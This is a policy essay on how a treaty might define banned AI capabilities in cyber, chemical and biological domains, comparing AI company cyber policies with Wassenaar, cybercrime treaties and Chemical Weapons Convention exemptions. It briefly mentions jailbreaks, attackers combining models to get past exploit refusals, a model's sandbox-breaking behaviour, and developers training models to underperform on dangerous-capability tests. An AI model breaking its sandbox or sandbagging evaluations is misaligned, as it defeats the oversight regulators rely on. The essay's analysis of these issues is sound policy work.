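The policy in the table dates from just after this episode. Anthropic wanted to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models could find, and to block "high-uplift" finding, meaning searches for flaws that those models could not find. This distinction is sensible as a statement of what matters, because if everyone already has a tool that finds a flaw, refusing to find it mostly keeps it from being fixed.

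A line based on how difficult a flaw is to find is hard to apply. When a person asks a model to check some code, neither the person nor the classifier yet knows what is wrong with it, so neither can tell how difficult the flaw will be to find. The line also shifts whenever another company releases a better model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would have rated a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before then as serious, but would now give the same jailbreak its lowest rating because every scanner detects the flaw.

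Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, has a simpler boundary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that all users may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reported that the company told customers they could use the model to discover vulnerabilities "though not to develop exploits for them". Anthropic credited the change with part of a 60% reduction in false positives.

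Anthropic seems to have stopped trying to separate hard-to-find vulnerabilities from easy ones, at least in source code. This is a real concession, since Fable 5.1 was better at cyber tasks than the model it replaced. I think it was the right one. Defenders must find a flaw before they can repair it, but many repairs don't require an exploit.

Whether finding a flaw helps defenders more than attackers depends on whether the flaw gets fixed. A browser maker can repair a bug and update most users within days, so each discovery leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. The manufacturer of an old factory controller may have gone out of business, so a newly discovered flaw could stay open for as long as the machine runs. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws does more good than harm. That view is persuasive for software that somebody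 maintains, but much less so for unmaintained software like the controller's.

An attacker could also find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and use a different model to write the exploit. In the Amazon case, Anthropic found in its own tests that every other model could write the demonstration. The ban on exploits therefore protects people mainly where the exploit is hard to write, as with the crash that takes an expert weeks to exploit. Those may well be the most important cases, but the protection lasts only until a less restricted model can write such exploits.

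Anthropic kept the boundary in Fable 5.2, which still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Defenders stand to gain from Mythos 5.2, a less restricted model. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics across the two models' respective scanning campaigns.

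OpenAI has also split access to its cyber functions. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5.1 names a step in the chain, so a programmer can predict what it will block more easily than with OpenAI's rule, which depends on how difficult or powerful the help is. But OpenAI's approach could in principle allow a simple demonstration while refusing a sophisticated exploit, which would suit the hospital's programmers better.

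### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments tried to separate attack tools from defensive work long before these models existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which some forty states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling spyware to repressive governments.

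To meet the definition, software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective measures. It also had to extract or change data, or change a program's normal course so that it would carry out instructions from outside. A great many exploits change a program in this way, including the harmless demonstrations that researchers write.

The drafters tried to be careful by controlling only the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, rather than the software itself. But in export law, "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher in Texas might need a licence to email a company in Japan an explanation of how an exploit worked, even if the company would use it to fix its own product. Information in the public domain was exempt, so the researcher could be freer to publish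 the flaw than to warn the one company able to fix it.

Security researchers objected loudly when the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, and the government returned to renegotiate the international text. Moussouris, who served on the US group of technical experts, recalls that the 2013 language threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders" because it covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

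In December 2017 the members changed the wording in three main ways:

- They stated that the controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They defined disclosure as identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, for the purpose of resolving it.
- They replaced "operation" of, and "communication with", intrusion software with "command and control". A laboratory that runs captured malware to study it is operating the malware, but isn't directing it on a victim's machine.
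- They excluded software that only delivers updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator, provided the result isn't itself intrusion software or a controlled tool for it.

The disclosure exemption is the most useful model for an AI rule because it depends on who receives a piece of knowledge and what they will do with it. Nobody has to decide whether the knowledge itself is offensive or defensive, which is often impossible. But because the recipient and the use matter, a researcher who privately shares an exploit with a colleague who has no part in the repair can't rely on this exemption and may need another.

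Working researchers quickly spotted the fault, but the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct it, even though the passage was short and the arrangement is voluntary. A binding treaty on AI capabilities would probably be harder to amend, and the models would change far more in four years than exploits did between 2013 and 2017.

### Attack tools in the cybercrime treaties

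Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires parties to criminalise making, selling, distributing or possessing devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes. The requirement applies only when someone acts intentionally, "without right" and with the intent that the device or program be used to commit such a crime.

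The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters rejected covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, because prosecutors would hardly ever be able to prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying only on the user's intent. The chosen wording usually excludes dual-use tools, and the requirement of criminal intent protects most people who make or use the tools it does cover.

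The second paragraph of Article 6 explicitly excludes criminal liability where the conduct is not for the purpose of committing an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". A penetration tester can therefore own the same program as a criminal hacker without committing a crime under the article.

Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, copies this arrangement almost word for word. It keeps the "primarily" test, the requirement of intent and the exemption for authorised testing or protection. The main change is from "computer system" to "information and communications technology system". Governments that agreed on little else about cybercrime could evidently accept this wording, so it is a good precedent for an AI treaty.

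Both treaties leave researchers exposed if they test products without asking the manufacturer, as many do, sometimes because the manufacturer would refuse. The exemption uses the words "such as" before authorised testing, which makes it only an example, so the exemption could protect others too. But if a country treats the unrequested test as illegal access, the researcher had the tool for the purpose of committing an offence, and the exemption does not apply. The UN convention encourages states to recognise the contributions of legitimate security researchers, but only as far as domestic law permits.

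The treaty wording also can't be carried over unchanged into a capability ban. A court applying Article 6 looks at a particular person and can consider what the program was for, whether a client had signed a contract and what the defendant intended, but a capability ban applies to a model before anyone has used it. Nobody designs a general-purpose model primarily for crime, so a "primarily" test would exempt the systems that prompted the ban. Without that word, the ban would cover all of those systems, but also the bug finder.

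Authorisation is more promising, but a model usually can't verify it. A tester can paste a client's permission into a request, but an attacker can paste in a forged one. Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, and that it will block such work in Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit access to known good actors. For now, a tester with a genuine contract gets the same refusal as a criminal, unless the tester's organisation has been accepted into a verification programme.

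## Choosing a definition: lists, purposes or test results

The cybercrime treaties define a forbidden tool by what somebody designed it for, which doesn't help with a model that nobody designed for crime. Drafters can instead list the forbidden things, as export controls do. They can forbid anything that its owner can't justify by a peaceful purpose, as the chemical and biological weapons treaties do. Or they can forbid any system that reaches a certain result in a test, which is roughly how AI companies define dangerous models in their own policies.

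Definitions based on lists, purposes or test results could each replace the vague part of the specimen clause, "capable of significantly assisting biological, chemical or cyber attacks", but they would cover quite different tools.

### Lists of named things

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention sorts chemicals into three control lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists "little or no use" for permitted purposes as one criterion for Schedule 1. In the table below, a precursor is an ingredient for making another chemical.

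| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons and close precursors that industry hardly needs | Sarin, a nerve agent | Testing detectors and protective equipment |
| 2 | Precursors and toxic chemicals with some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Inks and dyes |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large amounts | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics |

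The duties are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members may hold only limited quantities of them and send them only to other members, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and control*.

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of about forty governments that coordinate their export controls. Its lists cover chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins, and equipment such as fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. A vaccine maker can still buy a listed fermenter from abroad, but the seller needs a licence.

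Lists are easy to apply. An exporter can look up a chemical in a few minutes, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what anyone was planning. A short list can also cover many chemicals, because one entry can include a whole family of related molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules have only a few dozen entries, but the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), reports that members had declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals by the end of 2023.

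Lists go out of date, though, and AI probably makes this worse. Jogalekar (2025) points out in *The Sarin shortcut* that the schedules describe chemicals by their two-dimensional structure, while the body responds to a molecule's three-dimensional shape and electric charge. Software can search millions of molecules for ones that would act like a nerve agent but belong to no listed family. It can also plan a route to a listed agent from unlisted ingredients. Governments took 27 months after the first use of Novichok, a nerve agent, to add it to the schedules. Jogalekar's evidence is mostly about what software can propose, not what anyone has made with it, and he claims only that such tools make an attack "marginally but consequentially more probable".

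Jogalekar would have regulators look at what a chemical does as well as its structure. For instance, they could flag any compound that acts strongly enough on acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block. But donepezil, a common drug for Alzheimer's disease, blocks the same enzyme, and so do many insecticides. Flagging them is tolerable if a flag only starts an inquiry, as he proposes, but banning every flagged compound would take a medicine away from patients.

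The same problem appears if a drafter puts existing lists into the specimen clause:

> No State shall permit any AI system that gives instructions for making a Schedule 1 chemical or growing a pathogen on the Australia Group's list.

Yellow fever virus is on the Australia Group's list. Manufacturers make yellow fever vaccine by growing a weakened form of the virus. The Australia Group can list the virus without stopping this work, because listing only means that exporters need a licence. An AI ban that copied the list would prohibit models from helping these manufacturers.

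The toxicity predictor from the first section would be legal under this version, even if someone ran it in reverse to find poisons, because it gives no instructions for making anything. The tutoring program would be legal until a student asked how laboratories grow a listed virus. The clause also no longer covers cyber attacks, and it is hard to see what list could cover them, because nobody can list flaws that haven't been found yet. A drafter could list the most important kinds of software, such as hospital systems and power grid controllers, but then the people who maintain those systems would be the first to lose their bug finder.

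### Purposes, and the case of chlorine

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose instead of by a list. Under Article I, its members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted the same idea and spelled it out. Under Article II(1)(a), in the text that the OPCW publishes, toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". That exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II(9) gives the permitted purposes:

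- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The rule treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has both a permitted purpose and a stock that fits that purpose. Nearly all toxic chemicals qualify for this exemption. Anyone can claim a good purpose, and inspectors can't see intentions, so the second condition gives them something they can check, such as the number of cylinders.

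Chlorine, for example, appears on no schedule, though armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Suppose a town of 20,000 people disinfects its drinking water with chlorine. If each person uses 150 litres a day and each litre needs 2 milligrams, the town needs 6 kilograms a day, or about 2.2 tonnes a year. A waterworks that stores 2 tonnes has a permitted purpose and a quantity that fits it. If it stores 200 tonnes, enough for about 90 years, the manager would have to explain why. If a militia takes a single cylinder of the same gas from the store to release over a village, that cylinder is a chemical weapon.

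The convention's schedules identify chemicals for verification, meaning declarations and inspections, as Article II(2) explains. People often mistake them for the list of what the convention bans, but the ban comes from the general-purpose criterion. Hotchkiss and Clapham write in *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges* that any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes counts as a chemical weapon, whether or not the convention lists it. Novichok was therefore a forbidden weapon throughout the 27 months before governments listed it, and the delay left a gap only in what members had to declare.

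The schedules and the criterion make up for each other's weaknesses. The criterion still covers a new poison that the schedules miss. It can be too vague for routine inspections because inspectors use the schedules to decide where to go. Governments have still found the criterion usable in ordinary law. India copied the wording almost exactly into its national statute, as the text on Indian Kanoon shows.

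Its weakness is that permitted purposes can be stretched to cover prohibited work. A laboratory that designs new nerve agents may be working on antidotes, or may only claim to be. Ghionis (2025), in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence and Challenges to the Convention*, warned the convention's members that without careful oversight some AI applications may "blur the line between permitted and prohibited activities". The Biological Weapons Convention is the more worrying example because it has the same criterion but no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

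### What could stand in for type and quantity

Applied to AI, the criterion would forbid every dangerous system except those intended for peaceful purposes, and their type and quantity would have to fit those purposes. But a leading chatbot has no single purpose, since the same copy helps with tax returns, poems and chemistry homework. It also has no meaningful quantity for an inspector to count, because one copy can answer a million questions and making another costs almost nothing.

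The drafter would need other evidence of purpose, and there are at least three candidates.

Specialised training data is the closest equivalent to "type". A crop science company might train a model on chemicals that block acetylcholinesterase because it makes insecticides. If a company that says it designs sweeteners has the same dataset, an inspector has good reason to ask why. Checking training data could work well for specialised tools in chemistry and biology, but it works badly for general models, which learn from so much of the public internet that their knowledge of nerve agents doesn't show why anyone built them.

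Whether a developer removed safeguards might be more revealing. Someone who retrains a model to stop refusing to design poisons needs a reason. There are good reasons, however. Hong and colleagues needed chatbots without safety classifiers for their laboratory trial, and Anthropic gives trusted defenders Mythos 5. Removing safeguards is mainly alarming when the developer then gives the model to anyone who wants it.

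The group of users is therefore the best of the three kinds of evidence, and the most similar to quantity. The waterworks with 200 tonnes has more chlorine than water treatment requires. Similarly, a developer that offers automated exploit writing to anonymous customers gives access to more people than software defence requires. A regulator could check this from account records without deciding whether an exploit is offensive or defensive. This evidence stops being useful if somebody publishes or steals the trained parameters, because the developer can then no longer limit who uses them.

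With these substitutes, the specimen clause might read:

> No State shall permit any AI system that can assist biological, chemical or cyber attacks, unless the system is intended for peaceful or protective purposes and its training, safeguards and users are consistent with those purposes.

This works much better for the three small tools. The tutoring program is used by students and trained on textbooks, both of which fit teaching. A drug company can keep its toxicity predictor, but a public website that ranked molecules from most to least poisonous would need a justification. The bug finder is fine for people who maintain software, and probably for everyone if it doesn't write exploits.

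The general chatbot is still a problem because its purpose is to help with almost anything, so almost any training data and any users are consistent with that purpose. An inspector would have to rely on the safeguards and decide whether they are strong enough. That depends on what the model could do without them, which the inspector could only find out by testing it.

### Thresholds based on test results

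AI companies already sort their models by capability. Anthropic's policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

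The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the capability levels High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so the wording may change.

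Both companies use their thresholds to decide which precautions a model needs, and neither treats a threshold as a ban. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite classing it as Critical.

A treaty could borrow the definitions, but they don't set measurable thresholds, so somebody has to judge whether a model fits them. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model can help with known weapons without helping with novel ones. But an outsider would find it hard to check the boundary between the two kinds of help, and under a ban the developer would have billions of dollars at stake in the judgment.

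A drafter could try to remove the discretion by writing a number into the clause:

> No State shall permit any AI system that more than doubles the rate at which people with basic scientific training succeed at the tasks in the annex.

The two studies from February 2026 show how a chatbot's legality might depend on which tasks the annex contains. Much the same chatbots would be legal if the annex contained the central tasks from the laboratory trial, where AI didn't raise the success rate, but illegal if it contained the tasks from the computer study, where accuracy more than tripled.

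Laboratory tasks are closer to what people fear, but they are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues saw a 6.6% success rate without AI. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many as they recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A regulator would have to repeat the trial for every important model, and would be tempted to use written questions instead, which a model can answer in an afternoon.

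Written questions measure danger only indirectly, and they also test a lot of harmless knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory problems that vaccine developers also have to solve, so a ban on models that score above some level would ban models that are good at virology. Developers could also comply by training a model to do badly on such questions, which would make the model less useful to virologists and might still leave an attacker with most of the help they wanted.

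Tests also saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the results no longer separate them. On the virology test, novices with 2025 chatbots already outscored experts working without AI. A threshold at expert level would have seemed cautious when it was drafted but would now cover most leading models. Raising the threshold helps only until models reach the new level, and then the regulator needs a harder test.

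### Ability or uplift

The drafter also has to choose between measuring what a model can do and measuring its uplift, meaning how much it adds to other tools. A rule about absolute ability is simpler because testing it needs no comparison group. But it forbids a model for providing information that is already in libraries. Uplift is closer to the purpose of a ban, which is to stop AI from making people more dangerous than they would be without it.

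Unfortunately, the other tools keep improving. Suppose 5% of beginners can do some dangerous task today, and each new model raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4 over the model before it. After four releases the rate is

*5% × 1.4⁴ ≈ 19%*

If the rule forbids doubling the success rate compared with tools already on the market, none of the four releases breaks it, although together they have nearly quadrupled the number of people who succeed.

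Fixing the baseline at a date prevents this. OpenAI did so in its 2025 definition of High for biology and chemistry, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline covers more and more models over time. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so a model can count as High while adding nothing to what anyone can download for free. Banning that model would take it away from legitimate users and hardly inconvenience an attacker. Anthropic made much the same complaint when the government shut down Fable 5.

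Neither baseline is good enough for a prohibition, but a fixed one is reasonable for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, because a mistake there would lead only to an unnecessary inspection. This suggests using test results the way the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its schedules. A model that passes a threshold would have to be declared, examined and safeguarded. Whether it was forbidden would depend on a criterion like the one above, about safeguards and users. Saturation would then matter less, because a test that every leading model passes would still correctly identify the models to inspect. The arrangement would need an inspectorate, because without one it would probably be as hard to enforce as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

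### What the OPCW's advisers concluded

The OPCW has more experience than anyone in defining forbidden uses of chemistry, and in 2025 it gave a group of 15 experts a year to study AI. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), covers everything from pattern recognition and prediction to language processing, and treats AI as "an evolving ecosystem" instead of a single technology. That breadth suits a survey, but a ban with the same scope would be unworkable because it would include the software that reads an infrared spectrum.

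The group's 16 recommendations include no prohibition and no definition of a forbidden capability. The experts noted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though they thought it could contribute to certification standards. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leave political considerations to the OPCW's Director-General and the member states. A drafter therefore can't cite the report for or against a capability ban.

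It is more useful as a guide to what specialists would look for. The group suggested that companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis might verify their users, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and run "red-flag" tests for high-consequence abilities before release. The group also wants the OPCW to develop a list of signs of misuse. Possible signs include requests involving scheduled or highly toxic chemicals "without legitimate purpose", sensitive queries from anonymous accounts, and rapid work on new precursors with no clear commercial or research reason.

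These signs apply the general-purpose criterion to a person's behaviour instead of a stockpile. Unlike a model, a record of somebody's requests has a type and a quantity, so this is probably where the criterion fits most naturally in AI. It can still go wrong, because early research often lacks a clear justification, as the work on snake venom did before it led to captopril. The signs are also invisible when someone runs an open-source tool on their own computer, and the group found that such tools already exist for chemical synthesis.

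The experts largely agree with Jogalekar about lists. They reported that thousands of chemicals similar to known warfare agents may be comparably lethal but fall outside current controls. They recommended that the OPCW explore using AI to map these chemicals and to find new ways to make known agents, especially from unlisted ingredients, so that it can prepare for them.

Such a tool would be about as dangerous as chemistry software gets, and the people who want it are responsible for preventing chemical weapons. The list version of the specimen clause would forbid the tool if it gave instructions for making a Schedule 1 agent. The test version would forbid it if it would work well enough for beginners, even if no beginner ever got access. The purpose version would allow it as long as the OPCW kept it secure and controlled who used it, because protection against chemical weapons is a permitted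 purpose.

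## Writing exemptions: the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model

Nerve agents have protective uses, like the software that the OPCW's advisers want. A laboratory needs some sarin to check that a gas mask stops it. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore wrote an exemption with numerical limits, which members still follow.

### How a country may keep sarin

The rules are in Part VI of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. A member may make, acquire, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and quantities it can justify for those purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

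These four purposes are a closed list. The convention's general definition also allows "other peaceful purposes", which leaves room for almost anything, but the Schedule 1 list does not include that phrase. It also leaves out industry, agriculture and law enforcement, so factories and police forces may not keep sarin.

The annex also limits where a country can make these chemicals.

| Place of production | Purposes | Limit | Declared and inspected? |
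|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | The national limit of one tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. Vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines can't be set up to run continuously. A government that decided to break the treaty would therefore have to rebuild the plant before it could make a stockpile quickly, and inspectors might notice.

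A government has to give the OPCW a detailed description of a new facility 180 days before work starts. At least 90 days before each year begins, it declares what it expects the facility to make and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it declares what the facility made, used, stored and sent elsewhere. Inspectors visit more often when the risk is higher, and can monitor the site with instruments.

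Few sites need the exemption. The OPCW (2025) counted 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024, and inspected 11 of them that year. Britain has one, at the Porton Down defence laboratory. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), 11 British organisations also held licences to use Schedule 1 chemicals for research or medicine, and only two could make the chemicals.

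The record-keeping seems to work well among members that cooperate. Members declared 29 international transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals for 2023, and 28 of them appeared in both the sender's and the receiver's records. For the less dangerous Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold had discrepancies. The difference must be partly because 29 shipments are easier to track than hundreds of commercial ones. The OPCW (2026) also noted that three governments had filed their Schedule 1 plans for 2026 late.

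Declarations do much less to catch a government that lies. Syria amended its original declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and work on six warfare agents that it had left out. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 issues it had raised about Syria's declarations. The Schedule 1 rules give drafters a good way to supervise people who declare that they have something dangerous, but drafters also need a way to find people who don't declare it.

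### A milligram of shellfish toxin

Saxitoxin is a nerve poison that certain algae produce. Mussels and clams that eat the algae accumulate it, and people who eat the shellfish can stop breathing within hours. There is no specific antidote. The US Army once investigated the toxin as a weapon, and negotiators put it in Schedule 1 in 1992, although some had thought Schedule 2 more appropriate, according to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014).

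Food-safety laboratories need small, known amounts of saxitoxin to calibrate tests that measure the toxin in mussels. A laboratory on the Scottish coast might order three vials from a supplier in Canada. If each vial held 360 micrograms, as one supplier's did in the 1990s, the order would contain just over one milligram.

1. The laboratory checks whether it needs a licence. The UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025) exempts certified calibration standards and saxitoxin for shellfish testing, provided the quantity fits that use. If the laboratory wanted to make the toxin itself, it would need a licence.
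2. The supplier checks the destination. It may send the toxin to Britain because Britain is a member of the convention and the purpose is a permitted one.
3. Both governments notify the OPCW.
4. The laboratory calibrates its tests. If a laboratory in Norway runs short, the Scottish one can't send it a spare vial, because nobody may pass an imported Schedule 1 chemical on to a third country. The Norwegians have to order their own from Canada.
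5. By the end of the following March, both governments declare the quantity, the recipient and the purpose. OPCW inspectors don't routinely visit the laboratory, since it produces no saxitoxin.

The third step used to take too long. Both governments had to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer, however small. The real wait was longer because national officials need time to prepare a notification. American importers of most Schedule 1 chemicals must still give their government 45 days' notice under *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

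In September 1998 the OPCW invited scientists to The Hague to explain how the 30-day rule was affecting their work. *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) records that deliveries that had once taken days could now take six or eight weeks. Over 30 countries had monitoring programmes, and the only internationally accepted test needed saxitoxin for calibration. Nobody can predict when toxic algae will bloom, so a laboratory might run out of saxitoxin just when it had the most shellfish to test. Thirteen scientists signed a statement that the rule "puts at risk human lives", and suggested that transfers of less than 5 milligrams could meet the urgent needs.

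Members added paragraph 5bis to the annex. For transfers of 5 milligrams or less for "medical/diagnostic purposes", governments now only have to notify the OPCW by the time of the transfer. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates the change to 31 October 1999, 13 months after the seminar. That is respectable for a treaty, and much faster than the four years the Wassenaar members took with intrusion software. National rules followed. American importers now give three days' notice for these transfers, and Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals* specifies five.

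Five milligrams can be lethal, since adults have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram. But it is one 200-millionth of the national ceiling, and governments still report every transfer, so anyone who tried to collect a large quantity this way would leave a long record.

The new paragraph was narrower than the scientists' request, which had included research. A laboratory that uses saxitoxin to study nerve cells, with no diagnostic purpose, still has to wait 30 days. The change probably didn't restore the supply of radioactively labelled saxitoxin either. Deliveries had stopped except in countries that could purify the toxin themselves, and some research on antidotes had stopped completely. The most likely cause is the ban on re-exporting imports to third countries, which paragraph 5bis left in place. Under that ban, a company that imported saxitoxin to label it couldn't then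 export the product.

### Police use of anaesthetics

The convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of a powerful anaesthetic and stormed the building. More than a hundred hostages died, most of them from the effects of the drug.

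Whether the exemption covered this depends on the word "including". It suggests that law enforcement is wider than riot control, but the convention doesn't define law enforcement. It defines only riot control agents, chemicals such as tear gas whose effects soon wear off. The negotiators seem to have left the scope of law enforcement open on purpose. A report by CBW Events from a later OPCW conference noted that the convention's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident". The Red Cross wanted police limited to riot control agents, according to slides by Dando (2020).

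The law-enforcement exemption also lacks nearly all the conditions attached to Schedule 1. Members must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but not how much, and there is no limit on quantity, named site or routine inspection. A government that held an anaesthetic for police operations other than riot control could argue that it had nothing to declare.

In December 2021, OPCW members voted 85 to 10 (Lokmat Times, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 2021) that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). According to the OPCW's summary (2021), its scientific advisers had explained that a drug can be safe in a hospital but deadly when sprayed in a theatre, because an anaesthetist controls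 the dose for one patient, while an aerosol spreads unevenly among people who react differently.

The Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) makes several objections to the draft, and opponents of an AI ban would make similar ones. It says the draft listed no chemicals and didn't define "central nervous system-acting". It also says the draft could harm medicine, since companies were developing inhaled opioids and migraine drugs, and that "law enforcement" had no agreed definition, so each state had the right to decide for itself what the term covered. After the vote, Russia's envoy said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other areas, according to TASS.

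The medical objection is weak. The decision covers only aerosols used for law enforcement and expressly does not address other permitted purposes, so a patient can still inhale a migraine drug. The objection about definitions is stronger. The advisers distinguished drugs that act mainly on the brain from tear gas, which irritates the senses, but a government with a new chemical near that boundary could dispute how to classify it. A list would settle such disputes, though chemists could then look for a drug that wasn't on it.

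Russia's argument about sovereignty would defeat the purpose of having an exemption, because if every state may define law enforcement for itself, any state can exempt whatever it likes. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* observes that the ten opponents may not feel bound by the decision anyway. Nineteen years passed between the siege and the vote, so drafters should expect any ambiguity in an exemption to last a long time.

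Tear gas shows another weakness of an exemption without quantity limits. Police may use it, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. A government can lawfully buy any amount for its police, and nobody outside the government would notice if some of it went to the army. In 2024 the OPCW sent a team to Ukraine, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the front line. The analysis didn't establish who had used it.

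### Defensive research

Research on defence arouses similar suspicion, particularly in biology. Someone who designs a germ detector wants to know how an attacker would spread the germ, and may want to test the method. Other countries that hear about the experiment can't easily tell whether it is meant to stop an attack or prepare one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to settle such doubts. The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group* describes the long effort to give the convention verification tools.

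The chemical convention handles this better, because its rules are strictest for the purpose that is easiest to abuse. A country can have any number of 10-kilogram facilities for medicine and research, but only one for protective work, and that facility must also declare its methods. The 100-gram laboratory allowance excludes protective work, so nobody can make even a gram of sarin to test a gas mask without declaring the site. Some countries go further. Canadian regulations, on the Justice Canada site, allow only one licensed facility in the country for protective production, and American rules forbid private companies from making Schedule 1 chemicals for protection at all.

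In AI, the protective users would be people who test whether a model can help build a weapon, or who use it to prepare for new weapons. They need the model with its safeguards off, and they ask it the same questions an attacker would. They have a strong case for an exemption, but the chemical weapons precedent suggests that their conditions should be stricter than a vaccine developer's.

### What could replace the one-tonne ceiling

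Most of the Schedule 1 conditions have a fairly obvious counterpart for AI, but the ceiling on quantity doesn't. Eight countries once declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons between them. The one-tonne ceiling is far too low to rebuild an arsenal on that scale, but one tonne is more than enough for a terrible attack, so the ceiling protects against armies much better than against a single attacker. Much of the worry about AI concerns single users or small groups, so even a perfect counterpart to the ceiling would protect people less than the ceiling does in chemistry.

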